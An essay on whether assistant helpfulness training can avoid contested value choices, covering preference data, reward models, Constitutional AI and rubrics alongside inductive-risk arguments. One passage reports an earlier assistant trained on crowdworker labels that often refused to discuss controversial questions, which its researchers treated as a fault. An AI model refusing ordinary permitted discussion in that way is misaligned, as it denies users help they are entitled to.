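# Whether helpfulness training can be separated from contested value choices

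## How assistants are trained to be helpful, and who decides what a good answer is

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. This first stage, called pretraining, gives the model wide knowledge and fluent prose, but a pretrained model given a question may just as well produce ten more questions as answer it. Developers therefore add helpfulness training, which means all the training after pretraining that makes a model answer requests in ways that someone judges useful. In much of this training, someone compares two answers to the same request and marks one as better, and the training then makes similar answers more likely.

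Philosophers of science have long argued over whether scientists can judge evidence without bringing in moral or political values. Helpfulness training raises a similar question about whether anyone can say which answer is better without taking sides on disputed values.

Suppose a user writes that a headache has lasted three days and asks whether to see a doctor. Answer A reassures the user and lists the warning signs that would call for urgent care. Answer B urges the user to see a doctor now. Both are clearly written and contain no false statements, and a pretrained model could produce either. Someone has to choose which of the model's possible behaviours they want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains the need for this choice with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception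 but should not assert it half the time.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early version of the procedure, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 requests at this step. The contractors wrote most of the requests, and customers trying out earlier models supplied the rest. By this point, people have already chosen which requests matter and what a good answer looks like. For example, a contractor who answers the headache question with something like A teaches the model to reassure.

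OpenAI also chose the contractors, partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had already labelled, and the company applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

In the next stage, preference tuning, the model learns from comparisons between answers. People called annotators make these comparisons, though a model now often does so instead. Comparisons are attractive because, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on current practice, people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't have written it themselves. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

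Even the design of the rating scale affects the preference data. A five-point scale with a tie in the middle lets an annotator say that A and B are about equally good. Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no tie, so an undecided annotator had to lean one way. Anthropic then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a mild preference for A counted as much in training as a strong one.

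### What the annotators were told to look for

An annotator needs some idea of what makes one answer better than another. The most influential formula comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper that defined an aligned assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless". The researchers chose these words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what one wants from an assistant. They acknowledged that the criteria conflict with one another, that what counts as harm varies across people and cultures, and that all three are "at least somewhat subjective", so whoever deploys an assistant has to take responsibility for the definition. In their notes on harmlessness, they also call for "appropriate modesty and care" when an assistant gives consequential advice. This clearly applies to the headache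 example, but it doesn't determine whether A or B is the careful answer.

The following year, Anthropic trained an assistant on these criteria. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that they let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", apart from telling them that lying isn't helpful. Roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. When the researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

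The same project collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgements separately, and the two sets conflicted strongly. Models trained mostly on one set did much worse than chance at predicting the other. This is partly because Bai and colleagues had workers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour in the harmlessness conversations. The conflict is probably milder for everyday questions.

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote detailed instructions, which changed over the course of the project. It told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but prioritizing them in training would have required difficult design decisions that they left for later. The evaluation instructions allowed annotators to rank a much more helpful answer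 above a slightly safer one, except in "high stakes" domains, which included medical advice. The same annotator comparing two answers about a headache might therefore prefer one under the training instructions and the other under the evaluation instructions.

Under these instructions, training annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also report that, because of cost, most comparisons had only one annotator. Where two annotators would have disagreed, the training data usually records the view of whichever one happened to label the comparison.

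OpenAI's InstructGPT paper has a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", which describes three groups whose preferences shaped the model. The annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied the requests that made up most of the data for the later training steps, and they came off a waiting list that OpenAI had first seeded with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once, or one whose trade-offs everyone would endorse.

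### From comparisons to a score

Training needs more than a pile of verdicts. It needs a way to score answers that no annotator has seen, and for that developers build a reward model, a second model that predicts the annotators' judgements as a single score. The usual link between scores and verdicts is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the request and $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer A. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

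$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the answers that won their comparisons score above the answers that lost, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})$ over all pairs.

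Suppose ten annotators judge the headache pair and seven of them choose A. The best-fitting gap is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85 points in A's favour. The gap is the same whether all ten found it a close call and leaned slightly towards A, or seven firmly believed in reassurance and three firmly believed in caution. Lambert similarly complains that the score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with the annotator's culture and any nudges from the interface, and that developers then optimise hard for it.

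Outsiders can seldom check how assistants are trained to be helpful. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that finished language models get heavy scrutiny, but companies have rarely released the reward models through which values enter the system. Companies normally keep their instructions to annotators private too. Several developers now publish documents on how their assistants should behave, but almost nobody outside can audit whether the training data follows those documents.

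### From the score to behaviour

In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is only accurate for answers similar to those it learned from, and a language model that drifts far enough will find odd answers with undeservedly high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

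$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The developer sets $\beta$, the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

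$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the headache example, the balance between the two answers depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, and the reward model has learned the gap of 0.85 from the seven-to-three vote. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model gives A seven times for every three times it gives B, matching the annotators' split. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it gives A about 4,800 times for every B, so users would practically never see the cautious answer that three in ten annotators wanted. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so these figures are idealised, but lowering $\beta$ does favour the majority's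 answer. Whether the model still gives a minority's preferred answer therefore depends partly on a setting that looks purely technical and that engineers choose for other reasons.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which reaches the same target without a separate reward model. They rearranged the equation to express the score as a function of the language model's probabilities, then trained the language model directly on the comparisons. This method depends on the annotators' judgments just as much as the earlier one.

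### Principles, rubrics and AI judges

For some tasks, a machine can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. *RubricHub* (2026) outlines how the field moved from human comparisons to rewards based on such checks, and then needed another method for open-ended requests, which can't be checked this way. The headache question is one of these open-ended requests.

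One replacement for human labels is a list of written principles and a model that applies them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using about ten principles. They then had a model compare pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. Human annotators still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The method is more open because anyone can read ten principles, whereas tens of thousands of labels are too many to read and summarise. Somebody still has to write the principles, and the researchers say that they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the job. They add that a developer "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if the principles stay hidden.

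Researchers on the project also overruled annotators. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. The researchers regarded this as a fault, so they instructed the crowdworkers evaluating the new models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

A judge model works from a prompt that someone has to write. In one prompt from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge must decide, yes or no, whether a response is harmful, considering among other things whether it gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". The phrase closely matches Anthropic's 2021 notes on harmlessness. The judge model has to decide whether, for example, it is careless to reassure someone whose head has hurt for three days, using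 a sense of carefulness it acquired in earlier training.

A rubric is a checklist for one particular request, with a weight on each item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers to medical and scientific questions. In one version of the method, a judge model marks the items that an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weight of those items divided by the total weight. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

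Suppose a rubric for the headache has two items, "lists the signs that need urgent care" and "recommends seeing a doctor soon". Answer A satisfies only the first and answer B only the second. If the first item is essential, with a weight of 1.0, and the second is optional, with a weight of 0.3, A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.23. Swapping the labels swaps the scores. In the version that performed best for Gunjal and colleagues, the judge model sees the whole rubric with its labels and gives one overall rating, so the exact trade-off between items is not written down.

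The choice of judge also matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept the rubrics fixed, trained the same small model under five different judges, and tested the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria from physicians. The model's score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge, so the spread between judges was about as large as the gain from training under the weakest one. This shows that a rubric leaves a good deal up to the judge, but it is not direct evidence about values, because one judge may simply be more competent than another. Liu and colleagues improved the results further by pairing two judges and ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it also means that the model learns nothing from the most disputed answers.

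According to Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook on the subject, many of the most advanced training pipelines now rely on principles and rubrics, though people remain essential for setting the objectives. AI judges now do much of the work of comparing answers. The people who write the principles, set the weights and pick the judge now decide what counts as better, and they may be a smaller group than the annotators they replace.

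### Practical preferences and values

One could argue that most of these decisions are about quality and have little to do with values. Annotators' preference for clear answers over muddled ones, for example, seems different from a moral view. If the two kinds of judgement could be separated, helpfulness training could use only judgements of quality.

Research on training language models from human feedback does not clearly separate helpfulness from contested values. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers in this field. Some aimed at values, such as making text less toxic or more "pro-social". Others aimed at practical quality, mostly without asking whether people agree on what high quality is. The boundary between these aims was "not always clear-cut", and the popular criteria "helpful, honest and harmless" covered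 both. "Preference" meant usefulness in one paper, stylistic taste in another and principles of behaviour in a third. The reviewers themselves first classified two machine translation papers differently, although the methods were similar. Choosing between two good translations takes subjective judgement, even though translation looks like an objective task.

Kirk and colleagues go further and call words like "helpfulness" empty signifiers, terms that everyone approves of but each person defines differently. That may be too strong, since people who disagree about the headache would still agree that an answer about the weather is no help. A survey of what researchers wrote also cannot settle what is possible. Perhaps those researchers never needed a sharp line between practical preferences and values, and someone who did need one could draw it.

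The headache example is a fair test of whether anyone can rank answers A and B without relying on a value that other informed people dispute. It seems to be a practical question, free of party politics and religion, and both answers are accurate and clear. Annotators may still disagree about which is better, because each answer would do a different kind of harm if it turned out to be wrong.

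## What "separate" and "value-laden" could mean

Whether anyone can rank the two headache answers without taking sides depends on what "taking sides" means. It could mean that the annotator had a political motive, that only a moral view could justify the ranking, or just that the ranking will affect people's lives. Two people who don't distinguish these meanings can argue at length without disagreeing. Philosophers of science faced this confusion long before AI developers did, and most of their distinctions apply here too.

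### What the value-free ideal rules out

Under the value-free ideal, as the philosopher Heather Douglas worded it in 2009, scientists should keep the evaluation and acceptance of results "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". A scientist may choose to study a cancer drug because cancer kills people, but she may not let patients' need for a drug influence her conclusion about whether it works. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, adds that the ideal bars only non-epistemic values, such as justice or public health. Scientists may still prefer a theory for epistemic values, which supposedly serve truth or knowledge, such as how much it explains or how many cases it covers.

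*Four Traditions in the History of Values in Science (1867-2000)* (Brown, 2024) describes a near-consensus around the ideal for several decades after the mid-twentieth century. According to Elliott, most philosophers who work on the subject now reject the ideal, partly because of the consequences of being wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists four stages at which values may affect research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and applying the result. Philosophers mostly argue about the second and third. Helpfulness training has similar stages. A developer chooses which requests to train on, collects comparisons, decides which answers count as better, and releases the model. The value-free ideal allows a company to train on medical questions because it cares about health. It starts to apply when an annotator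 compares two answers.

The parallel is imperfect, though, because a scientist asks whether the evidence supports a claim, while an annotator asks which answer is better, and "better" is already an evaluation. Applying the ideal to annotation requires defining "better" in epistemic terms, such as more accurate or more relevant.

Philosophers also distinguish the ideal from the value-neutrality thesis, which is the claim that scientists can, at least in principle, assess theories without non-epistemic value judgements. The separation claim is closer to the thesis, because it is about what developers can do. If it were false, a developer could still have good reason to remove as many disputed judgements from training as possible.

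### Four ways a value can bear on a choice

Ward (2021) argued in *On "Value-Laden" Science* that philosophers had been using "value-laden" to mean several different things. A value can motivate a choice, justify it, help to cause it, or be a good that the choice affects. Ward illustrates these with everyday cases in a later handbook chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*

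Peter becomes a vegetarian to fit in with his friends. Reducing animal suffering would also justify his decision, but it isn't his motive. Keira wants to save money and picks the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter, and her son Randall then chooses the cutest of the ten. Frugality helps cause Randall's choice, although he never thinks about money. Finally, a city builds pickleball courts, and the residents fall out over line calls and court time. The decision damages community cohesion, whatever the city commissioners intended.

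All four can apply to a single choice by an annotator. Suppose she prefers answer B, which urges the user to see a doctor. Her motive may be to finish quickly, since B is shorter to read. The justification, if there is one, may be that missing a serious illness is worse than wasting an appointment. The causes include instructions from researchers who have their own priorities, so her position is a little like Randall's. Her choice also affects users' health and doctors' time.

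In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg explains why Ward sets the two causal senses aside. Someone chose every research project for some practical or moral reason, so all of science is "causally downstream of values". Saying that a choice affects things people value is just as uninformative when the choice carries inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Ward has in mind choices where a mistake would have practical consequences outside science, and it is "basically tautological" that such choices affect things people care about. Both senses also apply trivially to helpfulness training, since a company paid for the comparisons because it wanted a useful product, and the product affects its users. If that were enough to make training value-laden, even training on arithmetic would be value-laden, and there would be little reason to ask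 whether helpfulness training is.

The dispute must therefore concern reasons, and Ward thinks the argument about inductive risk makes most sense as a claim about justification. The philosopher Gregor Betz, who defends the value-free ideal, pointed out that a scientist facing an arbitrary choice could roll a die, so non-epistemic values need not decide it. Ward accepts that values need not then motivate the choice, but someone who rolls a die has given up on justifying it.

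An annotator could likewise toss a coin between A and B without finding out which answer is better. Over many tosses, the reward model would learn to score the two answers equally, and the trained model would give each about as often as the starting model did.

Sterkenburg notes that the philosopher Eric Winsberg rejects psychological accounts of values, including Ward's taxonomy, and prefers one based on the logic of decisions. The objection seems least damaging to the justification sense, since whether a reason supports a choice doesn't depend on what the chooser was thinking.

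### Contested values, shared values and tastes

Preference data record what someone chose but not why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that such data mix people's values with their tastes, fads and addictions. A moral disagreement then looks like a difference in taste. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the data contain both rankings but not the arguments about democracy or dignity behind them.

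The confusion is common in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 widely cited alignment papers and found that 79% never define values and 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. The pattern is clear enough, though the exact figures are somewhat uncertain because pairs of reviewers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

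A rough way to tell a taste from a value is to ask whether the person thinks others are wrong to choose differently. Someone who likes bullet points rarely thinks that people who prefer prose are making a mistake, but someone who thinks it reckless to reassure a person with a three-day headache thinks that anyone who does so is wrong. Tastes are also easy to satisfy separately, because an assistant can give lists to one user and prose to another. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar line between adapting how an answer is presented and changing the answer.

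Whether a feature is value-laden can depend on the case. Length is usually a matter of taste, but if one answer to a question about headaches is shorter because it leaves out the warning signs, preferring it means accepting more risk for the sake of brevity.

An assistant that relies on values nearly everyone shares takes no side in any live dispute. A value is contested when informed people in the affected population disagree about it, or about how it ranks against other values. The disagreement is often about ranking. Hardly anyone is against health or against sparing people needless worry, but people differ over how much worry an early diagnosis is worth. The word "informed" excludes disputes that would vanish if everyone knew the facts. The affected population is the people who use the assistant or live with its effects, so unanimity among 40 contractors doesn't make a value shared.

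### Four versions of the separation claim

With these distinctions, the claim that helpfulness training can be separated from contested value choices splits into four.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Value-freedom | Annotators can identify good answers using no non-epistemic values | An ordinary request where nobody can justify a ranking of the answers without such a value |
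| Agreement | Annotators can identify good answers using only values that nearly everyone shares | An ordinary request where informed people rank the answers differently because they rank values differently |
| Containment | Developers can confine contested choices to an identifiable part of training that others can inspect or replace | Contested choices that keep turning up outside any part that a developer could mark off |
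| Non-interference | Training on ordinary helpfulness data leaves a model's stances on contested questions unchanged | A change in stance after such training, larger than the chance variation between training runs |

A stance here is the position that an answer takes on a contested question, which may be support, opposition or neutrality.

Value-freedom entails agreement, since an annotator who uses no non-epistemic values uses no contested ones. The reverse doesn't hold, because people can share a value that has nothing to do with truth, such as wanting children to be safe.

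Agreement nearly entails containment. If annotators can rank answers without contested values, there are no contested choices in the ranking to contain. But contested choices could still enter elsewhere, for instance through the setting that determines how often a model gives the minority's preferred answer. Containment can also be true when agreement is false. A developer might admit that some of its judgements are disputed, put all of them in one public document, and let customers replace it with another.

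Non-interference is independent of value-freedom and agreement. Annotators who use only shared values might still reward a certain tone, and so push the model towards the politics of people who write in that tone. They might also impose a disputed view of parenting without affecting what the model says about immigration. But containment is worth much less if non-interference is false, because outsiders could replace the part of training labelled as contested and find that the model's stances came from somewhere else.

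Ward's charge of triviality doesn't apply to non-interference, although it is a causal claim, because it concerns a specific effect. Training obviously affects something that people value, but it is far from obvious that training on recipes and code changes what a model says about abortion. Sterkenburg notes that Ward herself thinks it worth studying how particular choices affect particular values.

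Strictly speaking, one counterexample refutes the claim that helpfulness training is value-free, or the claim that people agree on the values involved. But a developer could tolerate one odd request, so the share of ordinary use that the counterexamples cover matters more. Disagreement between annotators isn't enough to refute the claim of agreement. OpenAI's annotators disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, but some may have been careless or just preferred shorter answers.

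### Why a developer would want separation

Suppose a devout Catholic, a libertarian and a socialist all use the same assistant. None of them chose the company that trained it or the people who compared its answers. All three can accept the company teaching it only to be accurate, clear and useful, because they all want those things. But if the company also taught it a view about how to bring up children, at least one of them would have grounds for complaint, and the fact that annotators preferred that view would be a poor justification.

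The company may even be right about children, but *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates whether an AI system has the right objectives from "by what right those objectives are set and enforced". The article cites social media as evidence that the public can find a system useful without accepting the authority of whoever runs it.

This seems to be the strongest motive for wanting separation, and it doesn't require training to be free of values. A hospital acts on the non-epistemic value that sick people should recover, and nobody accuses it of taking sides. Agreement would be enough to give the company a mandate. Containment would give it a weaker mandate, since users could at least see where the company had made a disputed choice and perhaps change it.

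Kazeev and Phan defend a standard close to agreement. They want developers to train for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to treat these limits as a floor that no user's or culture's preferences can lower. Above the floor, assistants may adapt to people's differing values. Most users would probably say they want an accurate and honest assistant, but agreement on lawfulness is harder to find. Kazeev and Phan observe that people in some places treat bribery as an ordinary way of getting things done, and they would still have the assistant refuse to help. They justify the floor by what people aspire to on reflection. That may be a good reason for having it, but people who haven't reflected in this way have not yet agreed to it.

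### Gabriel's doubts about loading values later

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a philosophical version of the worry about mandates. Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who discovered the true morality could not persuade everyone of it, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel instead looks for principles that people could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them: looking for overlap in what people already believe, perhaps in support for human rights; asking what they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society; and combining their actual views by voting or discussion.

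He is wary of declaring an overlap too soon. An earlier review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Anyone who defends agreement faces the same risk, because two annotators can both endorse "avoid harm" and still choose different headache answers.

Gabriel also criticizes what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment first and someone can then load whatever values they like. Containment is roughly this thesis applied to helpfulness training. Some researchers have held the thesis openly. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues describe their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as it gets enough feedback.

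Gabriel's argument against the thesis starts from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. Moral theories based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism with happiness, have the same structure and should be fairly easy to encode. Other theories fit less well. If people have rights, nobody may do certain things to them however large the total benefit, and it may be difficult to guarantee this in a system that learns by maximising. Some theories require only that everyone has enough of certain goods, and others require an agent that can understand and test reasons. The seemingly technical choice of training method may therefore favour some values over others.

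Gabriel argues that having a system learn values from human behaviour doesn't avoid choosing values, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from and whether to leave out, say, sociopaths. People's choices can also be mistaken, so a record of them can't settle what a system ought to do.

Even "do what the user wants" requires a choice about what the assistant should follow. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets: the user's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if well informed, their interests, and some set of moral values. If a user writes, "Just tell me this headache is nothing," an assistant that follows instructions will say so, but one that serves the user's interests may well not. An annotator who rates one of these replies as more helpful has chosen one of these targets, knowingly or not.

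The point about reasons is weaker now that language models handle arguments with ease. The point about maximising holds up better, because the score in preference tuning doesn't reflect how strongly annotators feel. An objection that an answer violates somebody's rights therefore counts as just one more vote, and it can't block the answer unless a developer adds a veto.

But Gabriel claims only that the method "may influence" which values developers can encode, which doesn't make separation impossible. Developers who know that a method favours certain values can say so or use another method. Gabriel still treats openness to many values as a design goal, and thinks developers may have to pursue it deliberately. His argument is therefore a reason not to assume containment, but it leaves open whether a developer could achieve it.

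### Four requests

If a user asks for 17 × 24, the answer 408 is better than 398 on accuracy alone. If any ranking of answers is value-free, this one is. A ranking is less clearly value-free when both answers are correct and one also shows the working. A shopper wants the number, while a parent may want a child to learn the method, so the ranking depends on what the calculation is for. Still, hardly anyone would call this a contested value.

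Suppose a programmer asks for a review of the code behind an online shop. One review points out that attackers could read customers' addresses, and another suggests clearer names for the variables. Both are accurate, yet almost everyone would prefer the first, because a leak would harm people. Avoiding harm is a non-epistemic value, so the preference isn't value-free, but people still agree on it because programmers who ask for reviews don't want leaks. Kazeev and Phan would judge such reviews by the user's goal, and where people dispute the goal, they would treat choosing it as a legitimate value trade-off. An example might be code that tracks employees' movements, where a reviewer has to decide whether to mention the employees' privacy.

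A parent asks an assistant whether a nine-year-old may walk to school alone. One answer says that most children of that age can manage a short, familiar route after some practice, while another advises waiting a year or two. Both could cite the same accident figures and local law. Nearly every parent values both safety and independence, but parents disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, and better traffic statistics wouldn't end that disagreement. A helpful answer here seems to require a contested value choice, unless the assistant can leave the decision to the parent without favoring either side.

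The last request, for a summary of the abortion dispute, asks only for a description of a contested subject. The philosopher Hugh Lacey, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes neutrality, where a theory makes no value statements, from impartiality, where people accept it for epistemic reasons alone. A summary could be neutral in Lacey's sense, with no sentence for or against abortion, even if its writer relied on values to decide which arguments deserved space and whether to write "fetus" or "unborn child". Most people would want the summary to be fair to both sides, but they may not agree on which summaries are fair.

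Containment may nevertheless be easier for abortion than for the walk to school. Abortion is widely known to be controversial, so a developer can pick out the requests that mention it, then write and publish a policy for them. The question about the nine-year-old looks like a request for ordinary advice. It would probably go into the general helpfulness data with the sums and code reviews, where an annotator would settle it in a minute or two and nobody would record that it involved a contested value.

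Researchers could also use abortion to test non-interference. They could train a model on thousands of sums, code reviews and parenting questions that never mention abortion, then compare its answers about abortion before and after training.

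## Why the cost of being wrong enters the choice of a good answer

An annotator who ranks the two headache answers doesn't know whether the user is ill, so whichever answer she prefers will be wrong for some people who ask. Scientists who announce a result on incomplete evidence face much the same problem, and the best-known argument against the value-free ideal starts from it.

### From belt buckles to rat livers

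C. West Churchman made an early version of the argument in 1948, and Richard Rudner gave it its classic form in 1953. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. Johnson adapts one of his examples in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*. Engineers risk producing defective buckles whether they make them for trouser belts or seat belts, but they should demand much better evidence that a seat belt buckle is sound because a defective one could do much more harm.

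Rudner wrote about the last step of research, accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 2000 Heather Douglas revived the argument and extended it to earlier steps, such as choosing a method or recording data. Her main example, which she retells in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses, kept a fourth as a control, and after two years examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years three groups of experts re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was.

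A pathologist reading an unclear slide from a dioxin study can make two mistakes. Calling healthy tissue cancerous overstates dioxin's danger and may lead to needless regulation, while missing a tumour understates the danger and may leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s found less cancer, and its results helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Douglas argues that a pathologist can't decide which mistake to avoid more carefully without weighing human health against economic costs.

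Experts also differ in training and skill, so the differing counts don't prove that the pathologists' values were responsible. But the case shows that a judgement as small as labelling one slide can be uncertain and still matter to the public. Annotation is more like labelling a slide than accepting a grand theory, because an annotator labels one pair of answers at a time and other people build on her labels.

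### A threshold for plain statements

Douglas points out that institutions already set their standards of evidence according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

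Some simple algebra makes the idea exact. Suppose a claim has probability $p$ of being true. Stating it costs $a$ if it is false, and withholding it costs $b$ if it is true. The other two outcomes cost nothing. The expected cost of stating the claim is then $(1-p)a$, and the expected cost of withholding it is $pb$. Stating it is the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

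The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if a false statement is nine times as bad as the other mistake, it is 0.9.

Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, argues that the benefits of being right count as much as the costs of being wrong. He lists four values: the benefit of believing a truth, the cost of believing a falsehood, the cost of not believing a truth, and the benefit of not believing a falsehood. The formula can include all four if the cost $a$ includes the lost benefit of rightly staying silent and $b$ includes the lost benefit of rightly speaking.

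Other values don't belong in the formula. An annotator may badly want the user's headache to be harmless, but her wish doesn't affect how bad a mistake would be. Magnus, following Douglas, separates the value of believing a claim if it is true from the value of its being true, and only the first may affect what someone accepts. The argument from inductive risk therefore doesn't justify rewarding an economic claim because the annotator would like it to be true.

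In the headache example, answer A more or less states that the headache needs no treatment, and answer B withholds that claim. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that everyone gives the claim a probability of 0.98. One annotator thinks a missed illness is 99 times as bad as a needless visit to the doctor. Her threshold for stating the claim is 99/100, or 0.99. Since 0.98 is below that, she prefers B. A second annotator thinks a missed illness is 19 times as bad, so his threshold is 0.95 and he prefers A.

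If a hundred users all follow A and stay at home, two people with an illness go untreated. If they all follow B, 98 healthy people see a doctor needlessly. The first annotator counts the two missed illnesses as equal to 198 needless visits and so prefers B, while the second counts them as equal to 38 and prefers A. Someone who counted one missed illness as equal to 49 needless visits would be indifferent.

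The two annotators agree on every fact, and neither has made a reasoning mistake. If three of ten annotators put the ratio above 49, seven will choose A, and the reward model will learn the same scores as it would from ten people who split the same way because they disagreed about medicine.

Facts can still settle some of these disagreements. Both annotators would prefer A if the probability that nothing is wrong were above 0.99, and both would prefer B if it were below 0.95. Asking the user a question might move the probability out of the range where they disagree. A fever and a stiff neck would lower it, and a history of identical headaches that always passed would raise it.

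A better answer can have the same effect. Answer A also lists warning signs, which will prompt some ill users to see a doctor in time. If the list did this for just over half of ill users, the cautious annotator would prefer A as well, without changing her mind about how bad a missed illness is.

Scientists with the same evidence also reach different conclusions because they have different things at stake. In the early 1980s, when doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, Barry Marshall found a correlation between ulcers and a bacterium. The evidence was ambiguous, and most of his colleagues were unconvinced. Marshall, whose research funding was running out, swallowed a vial of the bacteria, fell ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus thinks Marshall and his sceptical colleagues may both have reasoned responsibly, because Marshall had more to gain from being right.

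### Refusals, warnings and admissions of ignorance

The same reasoning applies when an assistant has to decide whether to answer at all. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, so assume the probability of an innocent purpose is 0.999. An annotator who thinks helping one malicious user is 500 times as bad as refusing one innocent user prefers an answer, because the probability only has to exceed about 0.998. An annotator who puts the ratio at 2,000 needs a probability above about 0.9995 and therefore prefers a refusal.

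Nobody can estimate such a probability to three decimal places, so real annotators are probably guessing at both the facts and how bad a mistake would be. How bad it would be also depends partly on facts. For example, an answer does less damage if the same information is printed on the bottle.

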